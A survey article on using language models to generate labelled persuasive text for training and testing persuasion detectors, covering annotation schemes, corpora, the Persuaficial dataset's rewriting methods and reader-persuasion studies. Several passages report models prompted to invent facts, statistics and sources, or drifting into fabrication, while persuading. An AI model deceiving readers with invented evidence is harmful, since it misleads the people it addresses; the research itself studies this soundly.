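# Using language models to generate persuasive text for training and testing detectors

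## Persuasive text, detectors and the shortage of labelled examples

Persuasive text uses language in a specific way to influence the reader. Examples include advertisements, campaign speeches, opinion columns and state propaganda. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have built detectors, which are programs that label a text as persuasive or not, or identify the persuasion techniques in it, such as loaded language or an appeal to authority. Testing a detector requires labelled examples, and training one usually does too, but labelling by hand is slow and expensive. Large language models, which write fluent text in response to an instruction (a prompt), are another source of examples. A researcher who asks a model for a persuasive passage expects to know its label before reading it.

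Much of this work uses a definition from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) identify persuasive text by "a specific use of language in order to influence readers" in their rules for annotators, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, also treat it as a style of writing, and add that the text does not have to succeed in persuading anyone.

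Whether a text changed anyone's mind is therefore a separate question, which the wording alone can't settle. Whether the text is true is also separate. Piskorski and colleagues warn annotators not to confuse their task with fact-checking, since a passage can use a persuasion technique to make a true claim. Their label for appeals to authority covers both real and bogus experts. Authorship is a separate question as well, because a language model can write a weather report that persuades nobody of anything, and people also write propaganda. A program that distinguishes machine-written text from human-written text has not detected persuasion. Each of these tasks needs its own labels, and problems arise when researchers score a detector for one task with labels from another.

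### Six groups of technique

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams run their programs on the same language problem. One problem in Task 3 of the 2023 edition was to find persuasion techniques in online news. The organisers listed 23 techniques in six groups. The examples here come from the annotation guidelines.

- Attack on reputation: the writer goes after a person, group or thing and leaves the topic alone. "He talks like an EU official!"
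- Justification: the writer backs a statement with an appeal to authority, popularity, values, group pride or fear. "If Napoleon said so it must be true then."
- Simplification: the writer allows a problem too few causes, consequences or choices. "Either we raise new taxes, or the roads will become unusable."
- Distraction: the writer pulls attention away from the main topic. A company answers complaints about its product's quality by announcing a sale.
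- Call: the writer urges the reader to act or think in some way, without an argument. "Make America great again!"
- Manipulative wording: the writer relies on words that are loaded, vague or exaggerated. "How stupid and petty things have become in Washington."

Labels for persuasion techniques can be hard to apply. A sentence that mentions fear is an appeal to fear only if it uses the fear to justify something. Piskorski and colleagues contrast two sentences about Vladimir Putin. The first quotes him as saying that Russia must act in Ukraine because Ukrainian forces will otherwise invade, and it should be labelled an appeal to fear. In the second, a journalist writes that Putin is using fear to support his case. This should be labelled an attack on reputation, because the journalist is criticising Putin.

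The list can also be extended. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* reports that the organisers of a later competition on Slavic languages kept the six groups and added false equivalence and appeal to pity, bringing the total to 25 techniques.

### The human corpora

The studies of generated persuasion in the following sections take most of their source material from four collections of human writing. The collections' labels differ in meaning, most of all in what counts as "not persuasive".

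The SemEval 2023 news corpus is the most carefully labelled. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, describe 1,612 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, with more than 37,000 marked passages. At least two annotators independently marked the exact words in each article that carried a persuasion technique, and a more experienced curator then settled the differences with them. In practice, a paragraph counts as non-persuasive if no mark survived. Under the guidelines, annotators leave a passage unmarked when in doubt, so the non-persuasive class includes some doubtful cases. Neutral paragraphs can also be scarce, because the organisers sought out polarised material. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built the test set Persuaficial from human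 texts and wanted 500 non-persuasive texts per language, but found only 420 in German.

The English part of that corpus is older than the rest and consists of the articles from PTC, the propaganda news corpus that Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues published in 2019, with the labels slightly revised to fit the new rules. PTC had 18 techniques, about a third as many articles as the full corpus and about a quarter as many marked passages. Here a negative is a sentence (or a longer stretch) in which annotators marked no propaganda technique. Because the two corpora share articles, a good result on English SemEval news only weakly confirms a good result on PTC, and anyone who trains on one and tests on the other has to check for overlap.

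DIPROMATS, which comes from a competition on propaganda detection, consists of posts on X (formerly Twitter) by diplomats and authorities of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Modzelewski and colleagues regard it as compatible with the SemEval definition because its designers built on the SemEval work. Still, a post that is not propaganda may well be an attempt to influence somebody, such as an embassy's measured praise of a trade deal.

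ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, is unusual because the person being persuaded indicates which replies worked. Users post an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the original poster's view, the poster answers with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions and used the original posters' deltas as labels. In the version that *Change My View?* (2026) describes, a comment has the value 1 if it convinced the poster, 0 if it failed, and no value if it is only context.

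A delta thus marks a reply's effect, and "not persuasive" in this corpus means that an argument did not work on one particular person. A losing reply is still persuasive text by the definition above, because its author was also trying to change somebody's mind, often with the same devices as the winner.

Whether a reply wins a delta depends a good deal on factors other than its wording. Tan and colleagues found that where ten or more people joined a discussion, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. A challenger who had gone through five rounds of back-and-forth with the poster had almost no chance of winning one. Wording did help to predict the winner, but replies that were too intense did worse, even though intense language is one of the features used to detect persuasive style. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) reports that argumentative concessions,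 where a writer grants the other side a point, are almost equally likely in winning and losing arguments. The delta is also a coarse measure of persuasion, since it is one person's yes or no and, as *Change My View?* points out, almost certainly misses smaller shifts of opinion.

Modzelewski and colleagues nevertheless use ChangeMyView alongside the other corpora, arguing that other researchers have successfully applied the SemEval definition to debates and discussions. That is a fair reason to label the winning replies persuasive, but not to label the losing ones non-persuasive. If the 500 negatives are replies that earned no delta, which is the obvious reading of the corpus's flag, then both classes contain persuasive writing.

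### Why labels are scarce

Raw text is plentiful, but carefully labelled text is scarce. The ChangeMyView collection has more than a million posts and comments. For the SemEval news, Piskorski and colleagues report that labelling about 1,000 documents took eight months and more than 35 people, who also had to assign genres and topics of emphasis. The guidelines run to 60 pages. Using volunteers who joined as a side project did not save effort, because the organisers spent time teaching people who then delivered nothing, or delivered poor labels that went unnoticed until a curator reviewed them.

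Trained annotators disagree too. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, measured agreement in the campaign with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before curation, alpha was 0.342, below the recommended minimum of 0.667. Between two curators, it was 0.588. Agreement varied widely between techniques. Where two annotators had marked nearly the same words, they disagreed on loaded language about 4% of the time and on whataboutism (answering a criticism with a counter-accusation) half the time.

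Some of the disagreement arose because annotators labelling appeals to authority or to values relied on their own views of what counts as an authority or a value. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Propainsight*, cite a similar problem in earlier propaganda research, where non-experts struggled to keep personal bias out of their assessments. Researchers therefore turn to experts, and the datasets stay small because experts are expensive.

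But using experts doesn't fully solve the problem. In the SemEval campaign, professional media analysts drifted into fact-checking and used background knowledge that the rules forbade. Stefanovitch and Piskorski conclude that for most techniques, annotators disagreed because they didn't stick to the written definitions or fell back on professional habits like these, and much less because they perceived the text differently. If this is right, better training would fix much of the disagreement, but it would take more time.

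An easier question also helps annotators agree. Pauli and colleagues showed people two versions of a short text and asked which used more persuasive language, and by how much. Three crowdworkers, all with a degree in the arts or humanities, judged each pair, and alpha was 0.61. Alphas from such different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that labelled examples are scarce partly because annotators are asked to name exact techniques. However, comparing two texts does not establish whether either one is persuasive.

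A much easier way to get labels is to give every article the label of the outlet that published it. Earlier researchers tried this for propaganda and found that it can lead a model to recognise the outlet instead of the propaganda. The outlet's style is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the detector should learn.

Removing false articles from the web may leave less material for research on disinformation. This probably matters less for research on persuasion, because persuasive text need not be false and most opinion columns stay online.

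### Detectors and their scores

The shortage affects the two main types of detector differently. Developers build a trained detector by fitting a model's parameters to labelled examples so that its output matches the labels. A zero-shot detector is a general language model that is given a text, usually with a description of persuasion, and asked whether the text is persuasive. It needs labelled examples only for testing how well it works.

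Two numbers describe such a test. Recall is the share of the persuasive texts that the detector flags, and precision is the share of the flagged texts that are persuasive. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 100 texts, 50 of them persuasive. A detector that flags 40 texts, 30 of them persuasive, has a precision of 30/40 = 0.75, a recall of 30/50 = 0.60, and an F1 of 0.90/1.35, or about 0.667. A useless detector that flags all 100 texts has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00, and an F1 of 1.00/1.50, also about 0.667. The first detector correctly passes 40 of the 50 neutral texts and the second passes none, but F1 does not count correct passes. An F1 near 0.667 on a balanced test set is therefore no evidence of skill unless precision and recall are reported with it.

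Modzelewski and colleagues tested four zero-shot detectors on balanced sets of human writing. F1 scores were between 0.74 and 0.76 on the English SemEval news and on DIPROMATS. On ChangeMyView they were between 0.62 and 0.67, about what a detector would get by flagging everything. F1 alone cannot show whether the four models flagged nearly everything, but we would expect them to if the negatives are arguments that failed to persuade and the detectors respond to style. In that case, the low scores reflect the labels at least as much as the detectors.

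Whether trained or zero-shot detectors do better seems to depend on the task. Modzelewski and colleagues chose zero-shot detection partly because earlier studies had found that BERT, a small language model from 2018, copes badly with unfamiliar data after training on labelled examples, while larger models without such training cope better. Naming the techniques a text uses is harder than giving a yes-or-no answer. Liu and colleagues measured low scores for this on PTC articles, with an F1, averaged over techniques, of 0.206 for a small trained network and 0.068 for zero-shot GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

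Researchers use generated text to train detectors, to test them, and to study the models that generate it. Liu and colleagues used it mainly for training. Their dataset, PropaGaze, combines a few human-labelled articles with many more in which a model has inserted propaganda techniques. Data labelled only according to how the text was made is called silver data, while gold data has labels that people have checked. Modzelewski and colleagues used Persuaficial to test detectors but did not train any on it. Pauli and colleagues set out to measure the generators themselves. They had three language models rewrite short texts to be more or less persuasive, collected human scores for 2,697 pairs, and fitted a scoring model to those scores so that they could compare other language models.

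A detector trained on wrong labels learns the mistakes, and wrong labels in the test data make its score inaccurate. Pauli and colleagues treat a model's failure to follow the instruction as a finding. Their annotators' judgements matched the instruction less often when the model had been asked for more persuasion than when it had been asked for less.

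## Rewriting human texts to keep, soften or strengthen their persuasion

Researchers can generate text with a known label by having a language model rewrite a passage that people have already labelled as persuasive. They give the rewrite the same label, which is correct only if the new text still contains some persuasion. The model can keep the persuasion at its original level, make it less noticeable (subtle rewriting) or make it stronger (intensified rewriting).

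### A method from misinformation research

The method comes from work on false news. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) sorts seven ways of producing misinformation with a language model into three groups.

- Hallucination: a user asks for a piece of news, and the model makes up names, dates or figures that the user never wanted to be false.
- Arbitrary generation: a user asks outright for misinformation, either of any kind or of a chosen type and subject, such as a rumour about politics.
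- Controlled generation: a user supplies a text. The model paraphrases it, rewrites it, expands a single sentence into a news item, or works a chosen kind of error into it.

Chen and Shu used a single instruction for rewriting, which told the model to make the passage more convincing and keep its content, in a style that was "serious, calm and informative". They had in mind a malicious user who wants a false story to escape detection. In their scheme, paraphrasing would help such a user hide who first wrote the story.

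Chen and Shu's instruction to make a text "more convincing" and "calm" suits misinformation, because a false story is easier to believe if it reads like sober reporting. The misinformation label probably still applies after rewriting, since a change of tone doesn't make a false claim true. But a persuasion label depends on the wording itself. Calmer wording can remove the loaded terms and exaggerations that led to the source text being labelled persuasive, so it would be unclear whether the rewritten text should count as more persuasive or less.

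Modzelewski and colleagues adapted three of the controlled methods for Persuaficial, which they released in January 2026 and published that July at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. They split the rewriting instruction into separate instructions for subtle and intensified rewriting. They kept Chen and Shu's paraphrasing method, which required the same content, and added a requirement to keep the same level of persuasion. Their fourth method, open-ended generation, gives the model a short factual sentence instead of the full source text.

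The extra requirement on paraphrasing makes sense because a plain paraphrase tends to weaken persuasion. Pauli and colleagues had people compare persuasive texts with paraphrases by Meta's LLaMA3, on a scale from −3 to 3 where a positive score means the original uses more persuasive language. The average score was 1.13.

### Slanting text before language models

Software that slants a text on request predates large language models. *Valentino* (Guerini, Strapparava and Stock, 2008) presents a program that restates a sentence in more positive or more negative terms. *Trusting Politicians' Words (for Persuasive NLP)*, by the same authors (2008), describes the program, together with a corpus of political speeches, as a tool for working with persuasive language.

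*Generating Shifting Sentiment for a Conversational Agent* (Whitehead and Cavedon, 2010) explains how Valentino works. The user enters a short sentence and a target score between −1 (most negative) and 1 (most positive). Valentino looks up the words in lists of related terms, each with a fixed sentiment score, and adds up the scores. It then swaps adjectives for stronger or weaker ones, adds or removes adverbs, and replaces some words with their dictionary definitions until the total meets the target. Given the sentence "Bob admitted that John is absolutely the best guy" and a target of −1, Valentino produced "Bob harshly confessed that John is pretty an acceptable eunuch".

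The numerical scores used to control rewriting did not match what readers perceived. Whitehead and Cavedon built a close approximation of Valentino that changed one word at a time and used word pairs from the web to filter out unnatural substitutions. Of 155 bad sentences that passed the filter, 49% had changed too much in meaning. One suggested replacement for "winner" was "walloper". The researchers then picked the 100 most natural sentences by hand and asked six people whether each was more positive or more negative than its original. The judges agreed modestly with one another, but their answers did not correlate with the program's scores. Whitehead and Cavedon partly attributed this to the fixed scores, since a word's effect depends on its neighbours. For example, "long term" makes an illness worse and a vacation better.

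Valentino's designers wanted to use it in a mobile museum guide that would draw visitors to particular medieval frescoes. In *Ecological Evaluation of Persuasive Messages Using Google AdWords*, Guerini, Strapparava and Stock (2012) tested slight changes of adjective in advertisements for the frescoes. An advertisement with a "gentle knight" and an "African lion" got 31 clicks in 18,463 displays, while one with a "valorous knight" and an "indomitable lion" got 20 in 19,619. The difference was not statistically significant, and a second, smaller test also found no significant difference overall. The milder wording did better in some segments, such as when the search phrase "medieval art" triggered the advertisement, but the click rates there imply only five clicks against one. These results are too weak to show that milder wording works better, but they don't support the assumption that stronger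 wording has a stronger effect.

*Sentiment variations in text for persuasion technology* (Gatti, Guerini and colleagues, 2014) presents the same group's later system for varying sentiment, along with a framework for evaluating how persuasive the new sentences are. Today's language models don't have Valentino's problems with grammar and odd synonyms, because they can rewrite a whole passage in context. But the user now sets the strength with a phrase such as "more subtle", which is vaguer than a number.

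### The construction of Persuaficial

Modzelewski and colleagues drew 4,080 source texts from eight samples. Six contain news from SemEval, one for each language in that corpus, and the other two contain English posts from DIPROMATS and English replies from ChangeMyView. Each sample has 500 persuasive texts, except the German one, which has 580 to make up for its shortage of non-persuasive texts.

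Four models processed every source text: GPT-4.1 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. The researchers used them in July 2025, and all four are now well behind the best models. Each model applied all four methods, so every source text has 16 generated counterparts:

4,080 source texts × 4 models × 4 methods = 65,280 generated texts

Of these, 24,000 are in English. The total overstates the variety of the data, because the 16 counterparts of a source text share a subject and usually an argument. When Persuaficial is split into training and test data, all 16 should go in the same part, or the detector will be tested on passages that closely resemble ones it was trained on.

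The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to 0.8. At 0, a model almost always chooses the most likely next word, and at higher settings it varies its phrasing more. They took the value from Chen and Shu, who had used it for their open-source models. Persuaficial holds one output for each combination of source text, model and method, so any single text depends partly on chance, and averages over 500 texts are more reliable.

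Each sample also contains non-persuasive texts, which the researchers left as people wrote them. They can therefore compare methods by replacing only the persuasive half of a test set and attributing any change in the score to the replaced texts. However, because all the machine-written texts in Persuaficial are labelled "persuasive", a detector trained on the set could learn to recognise machine writing instead of persuasion.

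### The three rewriting instructions

For all three methods, the researchers tell the model that it is helping people who study persuasion. They give it the Joint Research Centre's definition of persuasive text and the names of the technique groups, then the passage and the language to answer in. The model must return only the new text. The rest of each prompt is specific to the method.

| Method | What the model must do | What must stay the same |
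|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Restate the passage | The meaning, the techniques and the level of persuasion |
| Subtle rewriting | Make the persuasion more subtle and harder to detect | The meaning and all the techniques |
| Intensified rewriting | Refine the persuasion for a stronger effect | The meaning and all the techniques |

The only outright prohibition is in the paraphrase prompt, which forbids the model from making the text more or less persuasive. The two rewriting prompts limit the model by instructing it to preserve the "exact meaning" and to "strictly" preserve every original technique. The shortened prompts in the body of the paper omit the instruction about techniques, so anyone repeating the work needs the full versions in the appendix. The full prompt for intensified rewriting, as printed, lists five of the six groups and omits simplification. This probably matters little,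 because the model is still instructed to keep whatever techniques the passage contains.

The prompts don't set a length. Intensified texts are longer than paraphrases of the same sources, on average by about 6% in English and 13% to 15% in the other five languages. Some of their added strength may therefore come from the extra words, and a detector trained to distinguish them from paraphrases could learn to rely on length.

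### An example: a library's Sunday hours

The four texts below are invented to illustrate the instructions, and do not come from Persuaficial.

- Source text: "The council wants to close the library on Sundays to save £9,000 a year. It is a heartless plan. Everyone in town wants Sunday opening. Either we fight for it, or our children will lose their only quiet place to study. Sign the petition now, before it is too late!"
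- Paraphrase: "To save £9,000 a year, the council plans to shut the library on Sundays. The plan is cruel. The whole town wants the library open that day. We can fight for it, or we can let our children lose the one quiet place they have to study. Add your name to the petition today, while there is still time!"
- Subtle version: "The council proposes to close the library on Sundays, which would save £9,000 a year. Some residents may feel that the plan overlooks the people it affects. Sunday opening has wide support in the town, and without it children might struggle to find another quiet place to study. A petition is open for those who would like to sign it."
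- Intensified version: "The council is about to slam the library's doors on Sundays to save a mere £9,000 a year. It is the most heartless plan this town has ever seen. Every single one of us wants Sunday opening. Either we fight for it with everything we have, or our children will be robbed of their only quiet place to study. Sign the petition now, before it is too late!"

The source text uses techniques from four of the six groups. "Heartless" is manipulative wording, and "everyone in town" is an appeal to popularity, which belongs to the justification group. The either-or sentence is a simplification, because the town may have other options, such as opening the school hall. The last sentence is a call.

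The paraphrase keeps all four techniques and changes only the words and the order.

The subtle version keeps a milder appeal to popularity and a trace of the attack on the plan, which it now attributes to unnamed residents. It loses the either-or choice, because children who "might struggle" could still manage, and it turns the call to action into an announcement. A reader who had not seen the source text might take this for an ordinary news item with a slight slant.

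The intensified version keeps all four techniques and adds emotive verbs ("slam", "robbed"). Two other additions break the instruction to preserve the exact meaning. "Mere" belittles a saving that the source text reported without comment, and "the most heartless plan this town has ever seen" is a new claim about the town's history.

### Why the instructions are hard to follow

A better writer could have kept the either-or choice in the subtle version. "The alternatives are Sunday opening and the loss of the children's only quiet place to study" is just as false a choice as the original, but it reads like a committee paper. Techniques that are patterns of argument, such as a false choice or an appeal to authority, can be kept in flat prose.

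A loaded word such as "heartless" counts as a persuasion technique because of its emotional force, so replacing it with a calmer word removes the technique along with the evidence of it. For such wording, the instructions to keep every technique and to make it harder to detect come close to contradicting each other. A model can then follow only one of them, but its output is labelled "persuasive" either way.

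Some source texts may use none of the listed techniques. For example, a reply on ChangeMyView can win a delta with plain evidence or by granting part of the other side's case. A model that softens such a reply may produce a neutral explanation.

Asking a model to make a text "more subtle" also sets no limit on how subtle it should become. In Pauli and colleagues' study, models reliably weakened persuasion on request, across models and text sources, but comparing two texts doesn't show how much persuasion remained in the weaker one.

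The SemEval rule against marking doubtful passages makes this a practical problem. If a person had written the subtle library text, annotators might have left it unmarked, and it could have ended up as a non-persuasive example. In Persuaficial, the same text would be labelled persuasive because of its origin, and a detector that classified it as non-persuasive would be wrong. Such cases may be uncommon, since two annotators who checked 400 of the English texts found persuasion in nearly all of them. But they counted a text as persuasive if they found even one technique from any of the six groups, so a text could lose most of its techniques and still pass that part of the check.

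When a model is asked to make a text more persuasive, the label "persuasive" is safer, but the rewrite may be no stronger than its source. When Pauli and colleagues asked models to strengthen ChangeMyView texts, their judges' choices showed no agreement with the instruction. They suspect that jargon made these texts harder for both the models and the judges. Persuaficial uses different models, but 500 of its source texts come from the same forum, and the "intensified" versions of some of them may be no more persuasive than the originals.

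The prompt also asks for a stronger "effect", but the dataset doesn't measure effects on readers. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) presents *PersuasionBench*, a set of tests that includes 1.57 million pairs for the task of making a text persuasive without changing its meaning. The researchers built the pairs from natural experiments on social media, where the comparison arises without their intervention. These pairs are closer to evidence of what works on an audience, though, like ChangeMyView's deltas, they may also reflect factors other than wording.

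### Changes of meaning

Chen and Shu checked whether their paraphrased, rewritten and expanded texts kept the meaning of the human originals. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The points for the generated texts mostly overlapped with those for the human texts, so they concluded that these methods generally preserve meaning. This is weak evidence about any single text, because the two sets of points can overlap even if many texts differ in meaning from their own originals.

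*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human essays with revised versions of them. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the essays and expert feedback on them. Even when the model was told to make minimal edits, its revisions moved further from the originals in embedding space than human revisions did, and they moved in much the same direction as one another. Embeddings also respond to style, so some of the shift may reflect wording rather than content. Still, telling a model to make minimal edits evidently doesn't guarantee that it will change little.

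A small change can alter a claim. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that a model rewriting scientific claims often hedged numbers, changing "30%" to "roughly 30%". The hedged claim is less precise and harder to prove wrong. Human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite had kept the meaning.

This matters for subtle rewriting because models soften a text partly by adding hedges. Modzelewski and colleagues found more uses of "might" in the subtle versions than in the human sources. In the library example, "children might struggle" is a weaker prediction than "our children will lose", so the softening changes the claim. The same words can also be both an exaggeration and the claim itself, as with "everyone in town", so a model that replaces them with "many people" changes both.

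Softening can even reverse a text's position. *Stance Drift* (2026) describes models that fail to preserve a message's original position. In one recurring error, a model treats a cautious argument in favour of something, which acknowledges the other side, as an argument against it. Statements with negations and words such as "ban" also caused problems, and changing the prompt only partly helped. The subtle library text opens with the closure's savings and presents the objections as something that "some residents may feel". Another round of softening could turn it into a case for closing on Sundays. The result might still be persuasive, but it would no longer match its source, so comparing the two would no longer isolate the effect of subtlety.

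Rewriting a text to strengthen its persuasion is more likely to add content than rewriting it to keep or soften its persuasion. Pauli and colleagues warn that a model may fabricate material when it makes a text more persuasive, though they did not check how often this happens. An invented superlative about a town's history is easy to spot next to the source text, but a detector is given only the rewritten version.

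## Writing persuasive text from a neutral factual sentence

In open-ended generation, Persuaficial's fourth method, the model writes persuasive text from one neutral sentence on the same subject as the human passage, without access to the passage itself.

### The two steps

Modzelewski and colleagues start with the same 4,080 persuasive texts they use for rewriting. In the first step, they tell a model that it is a journalist's assistant and ask it to restate each text as a single neutral sentence that keeps the meaning and makes sense on its own. The model may not add information or people, or use phrases like "The speaker said".

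In the second step, a model receives only that sentence and writes a short text that "must contain persuasion". The prompt includes the same definition of persuasive text as the rewriting prompts and names all six groups of techniques. It doesn't specify anything else, including the length, the tone or which techniques to use.

For the library text in the previous section, the first step might produce the sentence "The council wants to close the library on Sundays to save £9,000 a year." A model could then use that sentence to write either of the texts below. These are again illustrations and do not come from Persuaficial.

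- Against the closure: "Our library is the beating heart of this town, and the council wants to lock its doors every Sunday for a paltry £9,000 a year. Sunday is the only day when many working parents can visit. Teachers warn that reading will suffer. Call your councillor today and save our Sundays!"
- For the closure: "Why pay to heat an almost empty building? Sunday is the library's quietest day, and closing it would save £9,000 a year for the services that families really need. Responsible councils spend wisely. Support this sensible plan!"

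The source text opposed the closure, but the neutral sentence omits this, so both texts follow the instruction. The first model could have kept more of the original position by writing, "There is a petition against the council's plan to close the library on Sundays, which would save £9,000 a year." The second model would then be more likely to argue against the closure.

Keeping an opinion in a neutral sentence is difficult, though. The guidelines for checking the sentences require them to describe without evaluating or advising, and count it as an error to restate an opinion as fact. A journalist would normally attribute the opinion to whoever holds it, but the prompt forbids that. Two annotators still accepted about 91% of the sentences in a sample, so most source texts evidently contain something that can be stated neutrally. The neutral sentence probably preserves a text's main claim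 best when it is a claim of fact.

### What survives from the source text

A model that rewrites a passage works from the writer's arguments and examples, and usually keeps them even when it softens the wording. A neutral sentence keeps only the topic, the main claim and perhaps a name or a figure. In the library example, the neutral sentence includes the £9,000 but leaves out the children, the appeal to popularity and the either-or choice.

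Open-ended texts also don't keep the length of the source text. In English they average 60 words, against 110 to 118 for the other three methods. In the other five languages they average 58 to 76 words, although the human texts average only 40 to 48. The models seem to write "a short text" at about the same length, whatever the length of the original.

The models also seem to use some techniques more than others. Modzelewski and colleagues compared 196 features of language in the English texts with those in the human sources. For three of the four models, commands were among the five features that differed most, and were far more common in the open-ended texts. Gemma's texts also contained fewer linking words for cause and purpose, such as "because". This evidence is indirect, since the researchers counted features of grammar and not persuasion techniques. But it suggests that a model with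 a free choice of technique often urges the reader to act, and that Gemma, at least, gives fewer reasons.

### Consequences for the label

In open-ended generation, the first step deliberately removes the original persuasion, so the label depends only on whether the second model follows its instruction. That instruction is easy to follow because a single loaded adjective is enough and the model doesn't have to hide the persuasion, as it does in subtle rewriting. These texts are also the easiest for zero-shot detectors to flag.

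However, the generated text is then labelled only as "persuasive". A SemEval annotator may have marked a false choice in the source text, but the new text may contain an appeal to fear instead. To train a detector to name techniques, people therefore have to label the generated texts from scratch. The strength of the persuasion is also harder to judge, because there is no human-written version with the same content to compare it with.

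The source text doesn't need to be persuasive, because the persuasion comes from the instruction. A researcher could extract neutral sentences from the non-persuasive half of a corpus and have a model write persuasive texts from them. The persuasive and non-persuasive texts would then cover the same subjects, so a detector couldn't tell them apart by subject. Persuaficial uses only the persuasive half. It also lacks machine-written examples without persuasion. Its neutral sentences could serve as those examples, but a detector trained on them might learn only that persuasive texts are longer than one sentence.

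### Less variety than the freedom suggests

Open-ended generation tends to produce less varied texts than rewriting does, because the model has to supply the arguments and different models tend to supply the same ones. In rewriting, the arguments come from the thousands of people who wrote the originals.

*Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models on the same debate questions. In one set of debates, 65.3% of the main arguments in the human essays were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' essays. Asking the models for diversity helped, but a typical model still found only about half of the distinct arguments people made. The models also repeated general, hedged supporting points where people used concrete ones. The essays are much longer than Persuaficial's passages, so these figures may not apply to Persuaficial. Its subjects vary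 because each source text has its own neutral sentence, but the four models may make much the same case when they write from the same sentence.

### Invented facts

A single sentence rarely contains enough material for 60 words of persuasion, so the model has to add some. In the library texts, "Sunday is the library's quietest day" and "Teachers warn that reading will suffer" are both checkable claims with no basis in the source. The annotators who checked Persuaficial's open-ended texts compared them with the neutral sentence, which let them notice contradictions but not determine whether added details were true.

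A language model may add a lot to the claim it is given. Chen and Shu, whose misinformation study was the template for Persuaficial, gave ChatGPT a nine-word claim that the US Department of Agriculture had approved slaughterhouses producing horse meat for people. ChatGPT expanded it into a news article of several hundred words, adding months of consultations, rules on drug residues and the department's reply to its critics.

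Chen and Shu's version of the method had no summarising step. They took the opening sentences of false articles, because these usually sum up the whole, and asked for a piece of news. The prompts in their examples also specify a "serious and convincing" style, but they don't mention persuasion. Their texts count as misinformation because the input is false. Persuaficial starts from neutral input, and its texts count as persuasive because the researchers told the model to make them so.

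Neither kind of label is fully reliable. When Chen and Shu supplied the false claim that Barack Obama was planning a coup, ChatGPT wrote an article that spread the rumour but also noted the lack of conclusive proof and advised scepticism, so it no longer asserted the claim that made it misinformation. The horse-meat article, by contrast, is too persuasive to serve as neutral news. It calls the approval a "landmark decision", praises the department's scientific rigour and promises new opportunities for farmers. The request for a convincing style may explain this, but a researcher who needs non-persuasive examples can't assume that a model's news articles will be neutral.

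### Writing from a stance alone

Other researchers give the model only an opinion to defend, with no source text. The opinion determines which side the text takes, but the model has to supply all the facts.

The best-known early dataset of this kind dates from April 2024, when Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They chose 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. One of the 56 claims was that "emotional AI companions should be regulated". Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length, using four prompts:

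- Compelling case: convince someone who is undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- Expert role: write as an expert in persuasion, appealing to emotion, logic and credibility.
- Logical reasoning: justify the claim with convincing logic.
- Deceptive: make the argument as convincing as possible, with permission to invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The argument's score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers. If the readers moved from 3 to 4, from 5 to 5 and from 2 to 4, the argument scored (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. As a control, other participants read arguments for indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. The average change there was close to zero, so the scores for the other claims were not just noise from rating the same thing twice.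 Some readers may still have reported a change because they thought the researchers expected one.

The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, was not statistically significant. The deceptive prompt worked best overall, and logic and evidence worked better than rhetoric and emotion. This is a problem for detectors that rely on emotive wording, because a dry argument with made-up statistics may persuade readers more and show fewer signs of persuasion.

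The comparison with people is now out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. That study used conversations, where a model can answer objections, while Anthropic's human comparison used single messages from people with no particular training in persuasion.

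*Tailored Truths* (2025) also used a deceptive prompt, instructing a model to support its side of a debate with realistic-looking statistics and to include sources for them. A model may also become less accurate without being told to invent anything. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive in conversation also made their statements less accurate.

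### Reusing the ratings as labels

Anthropic released the claims, arguments and scores, and other researchers have since used them to train and test programs. Like the deltas in ChangeMyView, the scores measure an effect on readers, so an argument with a low score is still persuasive text. Even the control arguments about the freezing point of water are persuasive text, because they were written to talk readers out of a fact.

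*Persuasion Index* (2026) turns the agreement ratings from Anthropic's readers into a yes-or-no label, with "yes" for an argument that raised a reader's agreement by more than one point. Most of the readers moved by one point or not at all, so an argument that a model wrote to convince people can get a "no". This label suits research on what works on readers, but a detector of persuasive language trained on it would learn to separate effective arguments from ineffective ones instead of persuasive text from neutral text.

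*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) keeps the full scale. The program gets the claim, the argument and the reader's first rating, and has to predict the second. Because readers' ratings changed so little, a program could do fairly well by repeating the first rating without using the argument. The 3,939 samples contain only about 1,300 different arguments, with three readers for each, so researchers need to split them for training and testing as carefully as they would split Persuaficial.

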